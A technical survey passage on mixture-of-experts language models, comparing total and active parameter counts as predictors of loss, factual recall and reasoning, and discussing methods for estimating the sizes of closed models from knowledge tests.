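Tian and colleagues derived the formula from runs of at most 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so they tested it on a larger model. Ling-mini-beta has 17.5 billion total parameters and 0.85 billion active ones, and uses 13 of its 385 experts on each token. They predicted a leverage of more than 7, which implies a dense-equivalent size of about 6 billion parameters. They then trained it and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The dense model learned faster at first, but their final training losses differed by only about 0.01. Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 across a wide set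 of benchmarks, and the dense model averaged 44.0. This is strong evidence for the formula at that size, since the two models shared their data and most of their training method.

### The square-root rule

Practitioners more often use a formula that needs no fitted coefficients:

dense-equivalent size ≈ √(total parameters × active parameters)

One way to estimate a sparse model's equivalent dense size is to take the geometric mean of its total and active parameter counts. One early source is a Stanford lecture by Albert Jiang of Mistral AI, the first author of *Mixtral of Experts*. According to Recall's *Stanford CS25* (2024), a machine-written summary of the lecture, Jiang considered the geometric mean a good rule of thumb for capability but warned that the result also depends on training quality and how much a model learns from each token.

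The rule gives √(46.7 × 12.9), or about 25 billion parameters, for Mixtral and √(671 × 37), or about 158 billion, for DeepSeek-V3. Both models did better than these figures suggest, since Mixtral roughly matched a dense 70-billion model and DeepSeek-V3 mostly beat a dense 405-billion one. Jiang's warning applies here, though, because Mistral AI's dense 7-billion model also outscored Llama 2 13B on MMLU. By that measure, the company's training methods helped at least as much as doubling the model's size, so a dense 25-billion model from Mistral AI might have matched a Llama 2 model of 50 billion or more. To test the rule, we need sparse and dense models from the same developer, or a scaling law fitted to both.

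| Sparse model | Total | Active | Square-root rule | Comparable dense size | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 experts, law of Clark and colleagues | about 28B | 1.3B | 6.0B | 3.9B | Loss |
| Eight experts, law of Ludziejewski and colleagues | 5.1B | 1B | 2.3B | 1.9B | Loss at 100B tokens |
| DeepSeekMoE | 16B | 2.8B | 6.7B | 7B | Benchmarks |
| Ling-mini-beta | 17.5B | 0.85B | 3.9B | 6.1B | Loss and benchmarks |
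| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30B | 3B | 9.5B | slightly under 32B | Benchmarks |

*B = billion. The total in the first row is an estimate that assumes feed-forward networks hold two thirds of a dense model's parameters.*

The DeepSeekMoE comparison, which Tian and colleagues cite, fits the rule almost perfectly. The rule overestimates the equivalent dense size in the two rows above it, where the experts are few or large, and greatly underestimates it for Ling-mini-beta, which has hundreds of small experts.

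The Qwen3 comparison is the most striking but the least controlled. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, pointed out that Alibaba's dense Qwen3-32B was only slightly better than its sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B on benchmarks covering mathematics, coding and tool use. By that measure, the sparse model's equivalent dense size is more than three times what the rule gives. But these are finished models, and the later stages of training can raise such scores a great deal without changing a model's size.

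The rule errs in both directions, even among recent models. On Hacker News, the commenter coder543 called it outdated but agreed that the sparse Qwen 3.5 122B-A10B is close to the dense 27B model of the same series. The rule gives a dense equivalent of 35 billion parameters, which is too high by that comparison. coder543 also found the sparse model better in ways that benchmarks miss, such as having more built-in knowledge. This is one user's impression, though it fits what controlled experiments have found about knowledge.

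Tian and colleagues' formula helps explain why the rule works in some cases. The square root of total times active parameters equals the active parameters divided by the square root of the activation ratio, so the rule implies a leverage of 1 / ratio^0.5. In Tian and colleagues' formula, the power p for small experts is also 0.50 at a budget of 10²⁰ FLOP, a small research run, but rises to 0.65 at 10²² FLOP. If the formula is right, a fixed square root increasingly underrates sparse models as budgets grow.

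For DeepSeek-V3, which runs 9 of 257 experts on each token and has a g of 7, the formula gives a leverage of about 12 at the model's training compute of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Multiplying this by the model's 37 billion active parameters gives a dense equivalent of roughly 440 billion, almost three times the square-root estimate. This figure is an extrapolation, because the model's training compute is about 11,000 times the largest budget used to fit the formula. Nobody has published a dense model trained on DeepSeek-V3's data to test the estimate against.

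### Sparse and dense models of equal total size

Any average of the total and active parameter counts, including the square root of their product, lies between the two. But Ludziejewski and colleagues found that a sparse model can beat a dense model with the same total parameter count at equal training compute. Li, Lo and colleagues (2026) tested this in more detail in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion total parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion, not counting vocabulary parameters. They first searched for a good arrangement of layers and experts, then varied the activation ratio from about 9% to 58%.

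At 2 billion total parameters and 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, sparse models with activation ratios between about 15% and 48% beat the dense model. The best ratio was about 20%. At that ratio, the sparse model's error on new text was around 0.5 bits per character, which was 0.0064 lower than the dense model's and only 0.0049 higher than that of a dense model with 1.8 times the compute. The best ratio was also about 20% at 7 billion total parameters.

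The winning 2-billion-parameter model has about 0.4 billion active parameters, so the square-root rule would equate it with a dense model of 0.9 billion. Its advantage again came from processing 4.6 times as many tokens for the same compute. When the number of tokens was equal, models with more active parameters did better. The same sparse model is therefore equivalent to a dense model larger than its total size at equal compute, but smaller than its total size at equal tokens.

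Li, Lo and colleagues then removed the sparse models' advantage in data. They trained the sparse models on the dense model's text, repeating it up to about eight times, until the compute matched the dense model's. Repetition made the sparse models slightly worse, but the best of them still beat dense models. This decline is consistent with the experiments of Jha and colleagues, in which heavier repetition eventually reversed the result.

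The best activation ratio of 20% conflicts with Abnar and colleagues' finding that the best sparsity depends on a model's total size. Li, Lo and colleagues argue that the earlier models had too little training for their size, whereas their own had at least 20 tokens per total parameter. Their result applies when total size is limited, so it doesn't mean that developers in general should activate a fifth of a model's parameters. Those who can afford more memory keep adding experts. Tencent's Hy4-preview, released in August 2026, activates only 6.4% of its parameters, according to Raschka's list.

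### Why the measure changes the answer

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a sparse model may gain more on some than on others. Clark and colleagues fitted their law separately to several collections of text and found a different dense-equivalent size for each. For a model with 110 million active parameters and 32 experts, the sizes differed almost twofold: 370 million parameters on their main test text, 535 million on The Pile (a varied collection of documents), and 284 million on LAMBADA (in which a model must supply the last word of a passage).

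Dense-equivalent size varies more on tests of particular skills. Ling-mini-beta equalled the 6.1-billion-parameter dense model on average, but on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, it scored 35.7 to the dense model's 48.0. Its dense-equivalent size on that test must be well below 6.1 billion. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, it led by 75.2 to 68.6. The split between knowledge and reasoning is not consistent, however, since Ling-mini-beta also led on a harder logic test, Multi-LogiEval, by 61.3 to 55.6.

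Li, Lo and colleagues found a clearer split in their 7-billion-parameter models. They compared the sparse ones with a dense model that had the same total size and twice the training compute. Before any fine-tuning, the sparse models with activation ratios above 20% did better than the dense model on knowledge and worse on reasoning. Their equivalent dense size is therefore more than 7 billion parameters when measured by knowledge and less when measured by reasoning.

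The amount of distinct text also affects factual recall and reasoning differently. After fine-tuning, the best sparse model scored 32.9% on MMLU when it had trained on new text throughout. When it had trained on a smaller, repeated collection, it scored 24.6%, about the same as guessing among four choices. Repetition raised its score on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, from 35.6% to 48.9%, though reasoning scores overall changed little. Repetition would so have sharply reduced a dense-equivalent size based on factual recall, while one based on reasoning would have stayed about the same or risen.

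A simple calculation shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Suppose that a score depends on active parameters raised to a power a, multiplied by total parameters raised to a power b. In a dense model the two counts are equal, so the dense-equivalent size is:

active^(a/(a+b)) × total^(b/(a+b))

The square-root rule is the special case where a equals b. DeepSeek-V3 is equivalent to a dense model with about 76 billion parameters if a is three times b, which gives active parameters more weight, and about 325 billion if b is three times a.

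## Total parameters and stored facts

A model's recall of facts depends heavily on its total parameters. A model can add two numbers that never appeared together in its training text, because one method works for every sum. But it cannot calculate that Eliot, Maine, was founded in 1810. To give that year reliably, it must have stored it, and stored facts take up space in its parameters. In an MoE model, most of that space is in the experts, including those that are idle on any given token, so total size should be a better indicator than active size of how many facts the model has stored. Studies of released models support this, though the relationship is too loose to estimate a model's size precisely.

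### How many bits a parameter can hold

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. About nine such questions can pick out one year between 1500 and 2025, so a founding year takes about 9 bits to store. If we know how many such facts a model has stored and how many bits one parameter can hold, we can calculate the fewest parameters the model could have.

Researchers have measured how much information a parameter can store by training models on data that contain a known amount of information. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li used facts about invented people and found that dense models stored about 2 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues used random data, which a model can learn only by memorising, and added more until the models could store no more. They found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Because the methods differ, researchers usually give a range of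 2 to 4 bits.

According to Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li's estimate for MoE models was 1.4 bits per parameter, lower than for dense models. By that estimate, an MoE model can store as much as a dense model with 70% of its total parameters. For DeepSeek-V3, the equivalent dense model would have 470 billion parameters, almost 13 times DeepSeek-V3's active count.

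A released model stores fewer facts than these limits allow because it also needs parameters for grammar and reasoning. It learns a fact only if the fact appears often enough in its training text. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) found that models recall the founding years of journals better than those of equally prominent towns. Li's explanation is that every citation of an article includes the journal's name and a date, while a town's founding year may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia page.

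### A test with seven levels of obscurity

Li built a test of 1,400 questions to measure how much models know. It was first released in April 2026 and later revised. The test has seven tiers of 200 questions, which Li defined with six "landmark" models of increasing capability. A question belongs to the tier of the first landmark model that answers it correctly. The seventh tier holds questions that none of the six models could answer.

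| Tier | Landmark model | Example of a fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Capital of Norway |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | Founding year of Hunan Normal University |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (about 1T) | Founding year of Eliot, Maine |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | Founding year of Universitas Imelda Medan |
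| 7 | None | Country in which Tadekho Hill lies |

OpenAI's GPT-5 generated 401 of the questions. Nearly all of these were easy, because a model cannot reliably generate questions about facts it has not learned. Most of the harder questions came from the public database Wikidata and from publication records of computer scientists. Li excluded questions that a model could answer by applying a rule. In the revised version he also removed 89 flawed questions, mostly for ambiguous names, which left 1,311. A model's score is its average accuracy over the seven tiers, and a wrong answer counts the same as "I don't know".

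Li tested 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion total parameters and fitted a line to their scores. With N for total parameters in billions, it is:

accuracy (%) = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀ N

The line predicts 56% for a model with 100 billion parameters and 72% for one with a trillion. The gain from a tenfold increase in size was about 30 percentage points in the fourth tier but only 2 in the seventh, where most models answered almost no questions correctly.

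The fit has an R² of 0.91, which means that size accounts for 91% of the variation in these models' scores. The models span four orders of magnitude in size. R² would be 1 if every model lay exactly on the line, and 0 if the line predicted scores no better than giving every model the average.

### Total against active parameters

Among the 41 MoE models in the sample, total parameters predicted accuracy with an R² of 0.67 and active parameters with an R² of 0.41. Sturb and LawrenceC, who re-analysed the first version of the study, argue that this gap exaggerates the difference between the two counts as predictors, because active counts vary little in the sample, mostly between 10 and 40 billion. They prefer to compare how accurately a model's size, measured by each count, can be estimated from its score. In the first version, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and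 1.69 for active parameters, a much smaller gap.

Comparing sparse models with dense ones gives stronger evidence that total parameters matter. Li's separate fits for the two types put a sparse model with 32 billion active parameters at about 67% and a dense model with 32 billion parameters at about 47%. Both models have the same active count, so the 20-point difference must come from something else. When Li compared models by total size instead, sparse models scored only 2 to 4 points higher than dense ones.

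The sparse models' small advantage over dense models of equal total size conflicts with Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li's finding that MoE models store fewer bits per parameter. The released models differ in training data and in how readily they answer, and either difference could account for a few points. The sample includes only 41 sparse models, many from the same few developers, which is too few to determine whether a sparse model knows slightly more or slightly less than a dense model of the same total size.

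### Why the Densing Law fails for facts

On many tests, new models match older ones several times their size. Xiao and colleagues named this trend the Densing Law in 2024. They define a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. Effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. Across 29 open models, they found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Li uses 3.5 months.

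To test whether the law holds for facts, Li added release dates to the fit for 100 open-weight models from September 2023 to June 2026. Doubling a model's size was associated with a gain of about 4.5 points in this fit. If the density of stored facts doubled every 3.5 months, models of the same size should have gained about 1.3 points a month. They gained 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33), so they may not have improved at all.

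Li also compared models' total size with developers' published scores on four common benchmarks. SimpleQA has short factual questions, while GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions that require more reasoning.

| Benchmark | Models | R² against total size | Gain at constant size (points per month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.904 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.705 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.689 | 0.82 |
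| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.520 | 1.99 |

Among models of the same size, GPQA Diamond scores rise by 2 points a month, or about 24 points a year, so a high score may mean only that a model is recent. SimpleQA scores barely change over time at constant size, which makes them a much better indicator of size, although this result comes from only ten models.

Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the test of the Densing Law with adjustments for developer, model family and scoring method, and found no clear improvement in facts per parameter in any version. But they point out that Xiao and colleagues did not intend the law to cover factual recall, so Li has found a limit to the law rather than refuted it. There is also a physical reason to expect this limit, since a parameter stored in 8 bits cannot hold more than 8 bits of facts. If the amount stored per parameter started at 2 bits and doubled every 3.5 months,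 it would reach that ceiling in seven months.

Total parameters do not limit general ability in such a simple way. Willison (2026) noted that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, scored within a point of models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion on an index of general ability. If Li's result holds, the small model should still store far fewer rare facts than the other two.

### Recall of scholarly references

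Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested a different kind of fact. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and used an automated service to check whether the works existed and the details were right. Another model judged whether each work was relevant. (Smith co-founded the checking service, but the other authors compared it with human reviewers and found that it never accepted an invented reference.)

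Among 16 dense models, size predicted the quality of the references with an R² of 0.79. When the researchers extended the comparison to 28 models, using total parameters as the size of the sparse ones, R² was 0.71. This shows that sparse models roughly follow the same trend as dense ones when measured by total parameters, but it is less direct evidence than a comparison of total and active parameters.

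How much people have written about a topic also mattered. For the dense models, Smith and colleagues fitted this formula:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula explained 60% of the variation across models and topics. It implies that a model needs almost nine times as many parameters to do equally well on a topic with a thousandth as many scholarly works.

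Larger models also recalled more obscure works on the same topics. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The smallest models mostly produced text that only resembled references. When Llama 3.2 1B listed works on political science, eight of its nine references were the same book with different years.

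Even very large models have gaps in their knowledge. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion total parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million publications, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 publications. Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.90 on the rarer topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, though the rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the dense models used to derive the formula, the largest of which has 405 billion parameters. The sparse models scored somewhat lower than the formula predicts for their total size, whereas sparse models had a small advantage in Li's data.

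### Memory of famous texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) minimised differences in training data by using texts that almost every developer includes. Nikolić gave models short fragments of 37 famous works, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, and asked for the next word. He combined each model's accuracy across texts and fragment lengths into one index of memorisation. For 19 dense models, the index predicted size with an R² of 0.95. When he left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, every estimate was within a factor of two.

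Applied to a sparse model, the method gives a dense-equivalent size based on memorisation. The results for six models, in billions of parameters, are:

| Model | Total | Active | Dense-equivalent size | Lower bound on total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 32 | 667 | 405 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 670 | 37 | 434 | 405 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 | 17 | 156 | 111 |
| ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B | 300 | 47 | 89 | 44 |
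| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 | 22 | 90 | 104 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 80 | 3 | 51 | 35 |

All six dense-equivalent sizes lie between the active and total counts, at 30% to 67% of the total. The square-root rule underestimates five of the six. The percentage varies too much between models for a single multiplier to convert a dense-equivalent size back to the total.

Nikolić therefore reports only lower bounds for sparse models. Each bound is either half the dense-equivalent size or the size of the largest dense model that the sparse model clearly beats, whichever is larger. By his figures, the bounds for 16 sparse models range from 11% to 86% of the true size, and none exceeds it.

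The 86% figure is wrong, however. It is for Microsoft's WizardLM-2 8x22B, which Nikolić lists at 176 billion parameters, or eight times 22 billion. Readers can make the same error with Mixtral 8x7B. WizardLM-2 8x22B is a version of Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x22B, which has 141 billion parameters, so Nikolić's bound of 151 billion is too high. The other 15 bounds hold and are between 11% and 60% of the models' total parameters.

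### A broader test of knowledge

The testing firm Artificial Analysis has found the same pattern in facts of more practical use. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the firm's test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. When it announced *AA-Omniscience*, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that larger open-weight models tended to answer more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis (2025) later described accuracy as closely correlated with total parameters, and took the high accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro as a possible sign that the model was much larger than its competitors.

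Size did not improve reliability in the same way. The test also measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not give a correct one. This rate was 88% for Gemini 3 Pro. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B beat larger versions of Kimi K2 on a combined score that penalises wrong answers, because it guessed less. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, while Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Total parameters therefore help predict how much a model knows, but not whether it will decline to answer when it doesn't know.

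### Estimating the size of closed models

Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so Li used his fitted line in reverse to estimate them from test scores. His revised estimates are about 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and about 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5. These are the sizes of open models with similar scores. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction, so GPT-5.5 could have anywhere from 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters. The uncertainty is even greater above a trillion parameters because the sample has very few open models of that size.

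Two models that Li did not use to fit the line provide a check on it. He estimated 2.0 trillion parameters for Grok 4, which has 3 trillion according to Elon Musk, and 1.0 trillion for GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion. Both estimates are within a factor of 1.5.

Estimates for the largest models also depend on how the test scores wrong answers. The first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. It subtracted points for wrong answers but did not let a tier's score fall below zero, which helped small models that guessed often. Sturb and LawrenceC removed that floor and 131 flawed questions, and the estimate fell to about 1.5 trillion. They did not consider their own figure reliable either. Li replied that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models, and later dropped the penalty for wrong answers.

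Refusals cause further errors. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%. Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% overall, and the older model scored 72.6%. On Li's line, this gap in scores corresponds to a 22-fold difference in size, but much of the gap probably reflects Sonnet 4's greater caution. Li therefore treats size estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds.

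Nikolić's and Li's estimates differ widely for some closed models. Nikolić's method equates GPT-4.1 with a dense model of 122 billion parameters, while Li estimates 2.2 trillion. The two figures are compatible if GPT-4.1 is very sparse, because Nikolić's is then only a lower bound. But a range this wide is of little use to a regulator who needs to know whether a model exceeds a size limit.

### When rare knowledge matters for harm

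A model's knowledge of rare facts adds most to the risk of harm when a user needs an obscure detail and cannot easily find it elsewhere. An open-weight model on a computer without internet access can use only its parameters and the user's own documents. A larger store of facts could then help someone who lacks expertise, for instance by supplying details from little-known papers or pointing out a problem they had not thought to ask about. It helps less if the model mixes those details with confidently stated errors that the user cannot recognise.

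If an open-weight model scores low on a test of dangerous knowledge because it refuses to answer, the score is weak evidence that it is safe, since anyone who downloads the model can retrain it to refuse less. But retraining it to answer more freely does not supply facts that were missing from its training text. A large total parameter count shows that a model can store dangerous knowledge, but whether it does depends on its training data.

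Search tools make stored knowledge less important when the facts are public and easy to find. Smith and colleagues recommend retrieval for topics too rare for a model to recall reliably, and a small model that reasons well can use what it retrieves. But a model needs enough stored knowledge to search for the right thing. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a model without knowledge of the Model Context Protocol, which might respond to a question about "MCP" by searching for "Multi Client Persistence". Search also cannot supply facts that nobody has published online, and a provider that monitors searches may notice a dangerous search.

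## Active parameters and reasoning

Stored facts alone do not solve problems that need several steps of reasoning, such as finding a route through a network or proving a theorem. A common claim is that the ability to solve such problems depends on a model's active parameters, because they determine how much computation the model does on each token, while additional idle experts only add storage. Experiments on small models partly support this claim. Among models with the same total size, and in some tests the same training loss, those that do more computation per token reason better. In released models, however, post-training (further training after pretraining on general text) and the length of the reasoning a model writes before it answers can easily outweigh this difference.

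### Why more experts cannot solve a route problem

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) presents a theorem and a series of experiments in support of the claim. The theorem concerns a single transformer layer that must decide whether a network contains a path of exactly two links between two given points. For example, if direct flights go from Oslo to Paris, Madrid and Rome, and direct flights to Lima leave from Madrid and Bogotá, a passenger can travel from Oslo to Lima with one stop, in Madrid.

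To work this out, the layer has to compare two lists whose entries are scattered through the input. Only attention can bring the entries together, and it has to fit them into a vector of limited width before the experts run. If the network is large and the vector is narrow, attention loses part of the lists, and adding experts cannot recover it.

Jelassi and colleagues proved that the layer's width must grow almost in proportion to the number of points in the network, however many experts the layer has. A dense layer whose width equals the number of points is always sufficient. A sparse layer with the same total number of parameters is narrower because its parameters are divided among the experts. For example, a dense layer of width 1,024 has about as many parameters as a sparse layer of width 64 with 256 experts. With enough experts, the sparse layer becomes too narrow to solve a problem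 that the dense layer can solve.

The theorem is about width rather than active parameters. Its proof allows any computation after attention, so running more experts on each token would not help. It also covers only a single layer that answers in one pass, whereas a model that writes down intermediate steps can check Paris, Madrid and Rome one at a time.

### Phone books, shortest paths and real text

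Jelassi and colleagues proved that a sparse model can memorise data with fewer active parameters than a dense model. To memorise arbitrary labels for n random inputs, a dense model needs about n parameters. A sparse model of width m needs about as many in total, but with the right number of experts it uses only about √(n × m) of them on each input. For a million inputs and a width of 100, that is 10,000 active parameters instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

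They then trained small models on one task of each kind. In the memorisation task, models learned phone books of random five-letter names and eight-digit numbers. The largest book that a model could recall with at least 90% accuracy depended on the model's total parameters. One sparse model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many. In the reasoning task, models had to find the shortest path between two points in new 50-point networks. Adding experts helped little, and active parameters predicted accuracy better than total parameters did.

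Jelassi and colleagues found a similar pattern in models they trained on about 65 billion tokens of general text or mathematics. Sparse models matched dense models of the same total size on questions about world knowledge but scored lower on common sense and mathematics. The larger sparse models also had a wider gap between their accuracy on mathematics problems from the training data and their accuracy on new ones, which suggests they had memorised more.

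Comparing models at equal total size favours dense models, because they do much more computation per token and cost more to train. When Jelassi and colleagues instead compared models with equal loss, sparse models did better on knowledge and about equally well on reasoning. Their experiments could not separate the effect of active parameters from that of width, because every sparse model used two experts per token and only the wider ones had more active parameters.

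### Varying width, experts and active experts

In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) varied these factors separately. Their models had widths of 512, 1,024 or 2,048, had between 8 and 256 experts per layer, and used 2, 4, 8 or 16 of those experts on each token. They trained each model on 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them from mathematical texts.

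Adding experts lowered the training loss throughout. Scores also kept rising on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scores rose at first and then fell, even though the training loss was still improving. Models with more active parameters reached a lower loss before their GSM8K scores began to fall, and their best scores were higher.

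Even among models with the same training loss, those with more active experts did better at mathematics. The best activation ratio for mathematics also depended on the number of active parameters. When that number was small, sparser designs did better, as they did on the knowledge tests, but denser designs did better when it was large.

Nakamura and colleagues found the same reversal on programming tests, using models they had trained mostly on Python code. Repetition may have contributed, because they trained the models on the same code four times, and that much repetition harmed the sparse models of Jha and colleagues.

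Mathematics scores peaked at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion total parameters for 125 billion tokens. Knowledge scores kept improving in larger models. Mathematics scores probably peaked because adding experts leaves each one with less text to learn from. An expert processes an average of 31 billion of the 125 billion tokens when each token uses 2 of 8 experts, but only about 1 billion when each token uses 2 of 256. The amount of text does not fully explain the scores, though, since models with more experts in use did better at mathematics even when tokens per total parameter were equal.

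Very sparse released models may avoid the decline because their developers train them on trillions of tokens. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 22 tokens per total parameter and Kimi K2 on 15, so both are fairly close to the peak, if the peak occurs at the same ratio for models of their size. Nakamura and colleagues expect that more training data could make sparser designs best, even for reasoning.

More training text helps reasoning only if it is the right kind. When Nakamura and colleagues trained one of their designs on a trillion tokens, mostly general web text, its accuracy rose from 28% to 54% on TriviaQA but only from 32% to 36% on GSM8K.

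The share of experts a model needs may also fall as the model gets larger. In *DECO* (2026), a small sparse model matched a dense one when it used 15% of its experts, and a larger one needed only 10%. These figures cover general performance rather than reasoning alone, and come from only two model sizes.

### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

In Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, models with too many total parameters did worse than smaller ones, and neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation at answer time closed the gap. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, in which a model tries each problem several times and the training favours its better attempts. This raised GSM8K scores, but the gap remained.

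The researchers also had each model attempt every problem 128 times and took its most frequent answer. Scores rose again, but the decline remained. With still more attempts, the decline shrank in models that used eight experts per token but grew in models that used two. Increasing the number of active experts after training did not help either. A model trained with two experts per token did best with two when the researchers combined its repeated answers.

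This evidence is weaker for models with extensive post-training. The reinforcement learning lasted only 105 steps, and its effect may depend on the pretraining data. When Nakamura and colleagues removed GSM8K problems and similar material from that data, the decline still appeared before reinforcement learning, but the pattern after reinforcement learning changed somewhat. They left explaining this change to future work.

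### Where loss predicts the score

Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models reach a lower loss at a constant budget. In most of their tests of language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, a model's score depended on its loss, regardless of its sparsity. The lower loss of a sparse model should therefore bring a higher score on these tasks.

Reading comprehension was an exception. In these tests, the model receives a passage containing the information it needs, so stored facts help less. Denser models did slightly better than sparser ones with the same loss, possibly because they did more computation on each token of the passage. Abnar and colleagues consider this explanation unconfirmed.

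The studies thus disagree about whether active parameters still matter for reasoning when loss is equal. They matter in Nakamura and colleagues' models, matter only for some tasks in Abnar and colleagues', and do not matter in Jelassi and colleagues'. The choice of tests probably accounts for part of the disagreement. GSM8K requires a chain of calculations, but none of the tasks that Abnar and colleagues list does. Researchers also do not agree on where reasoning ends and memory begins. Jelassi and colleagues classify HellaSwag as a reasoning test, while Nakamura and colleagues classify it as a memorisation test.

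Training settings can also produce differences in reasoning between models with equal loss. Nakamura and colleagues trained models of the same design with different learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters. Among models that reached the same loss, those trained with lower learning rates were better at mathematics. A difference in reasoning at equal loss may therefore have a cause other than active parameters.

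Training loss was also a poor guide to test scores in *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026), which describes models that answer questions about images. Their router could assign more experts to some tokens than to others, with an average of two per token. As the researchers increased this form of sparsity, training loss kept falling, but test scores peaked and then dropped.

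### Strong reasoning with 3 billion active parameters

Post-training can greatly change how well a model reasons without changing its total or active parameter count. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia model with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters. The model reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with 35 of 42 points, and on those of that year's main international programming contests. The only earlier open-weight model to do so, a version of DeepSeek-V3.2, has 37 billion active parameters.

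The table compares Nemotron-Cascade 2 with three other sparse models, using scores from Yang and colleagues. Nemotron-Cascade 2 and Nemotron-3-Nano come from the same pretrained model, so they differ only in post-training.

| Test | Nemotron-3-Nano (30B total, 3B active) | Nemotron-Cascade 2 (30B total, 3B active) | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (35B total, 3B active) | Nemotron-3-Super (120B total, 12B active) |
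|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT February 2025 (competition mathematics) | 84.6 | 94.6 | 89.0 | 93.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 68.3 | 87.2 | 74.6 | 78.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 78.3 | 79.8 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 38.8 | 50.2 | 69.2 | 60.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks on a command line) | 8.5 | 21.1 | 40.5 | 31.0 |

*B = billion.*

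Different post-training raised the programming score by 19 points, enough to overtake a model with four times as many active parameters. The MMLU-Pro score rose by only 1.5 points, which is consistent with post-training adding little stored knowledge. Reasoning scores also rise over time among models of the same size, so a low active parameter count is weak evidence that a recent model reasons badly.

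These results are compatible with the controlled experiments, which compare models with the same training. Nemotron-Cascade 2 also learned partly from larger models, since its post-training data include millions of solutions generated by DeepSeek-V3.2 and its variant. Learning good reasoning from such examples may be much easier than developing it with 3 billion active parameters alone.

### Computation per answer

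The computation per answer also depends on how many tokens a model writes. Ignoring attention and the reading of the question, it is approximately:

FLOP per answer ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens written

The factor is 2 instead of 6 because answering requires no backward pass. A model that reasons at length can therefore use more computation on a problem than a much larger model that answers directly.

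OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives an average of over 20,000 reasoning tokens per problem for the smaller model on AIME, a mathematics competition. In an example from *The Price of a Second Thought* (2025), a dense 32-billion-parameter model without special training in reasoning reached its answer in 822 tokens. The two figures come from different problems, but they are enough for a rough comparison:

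| | gpt-oss-20b | Dense 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 3.6 billion | 32 billion |
| FLOP per token | 7.2 × 10⁹ | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Tokens written | 20,000 | 822 |
| FLOP per answer | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 5.3 × 10¹³ |

The sparse model does one ninth as much computation per token as the dense model but 2.7 times as much per answer. Its computation exceeds the dense model's total for an answer once it has written about 7,300 tokens. Attention to earlier tokens adds roughly another quarter to the sparse model's total.

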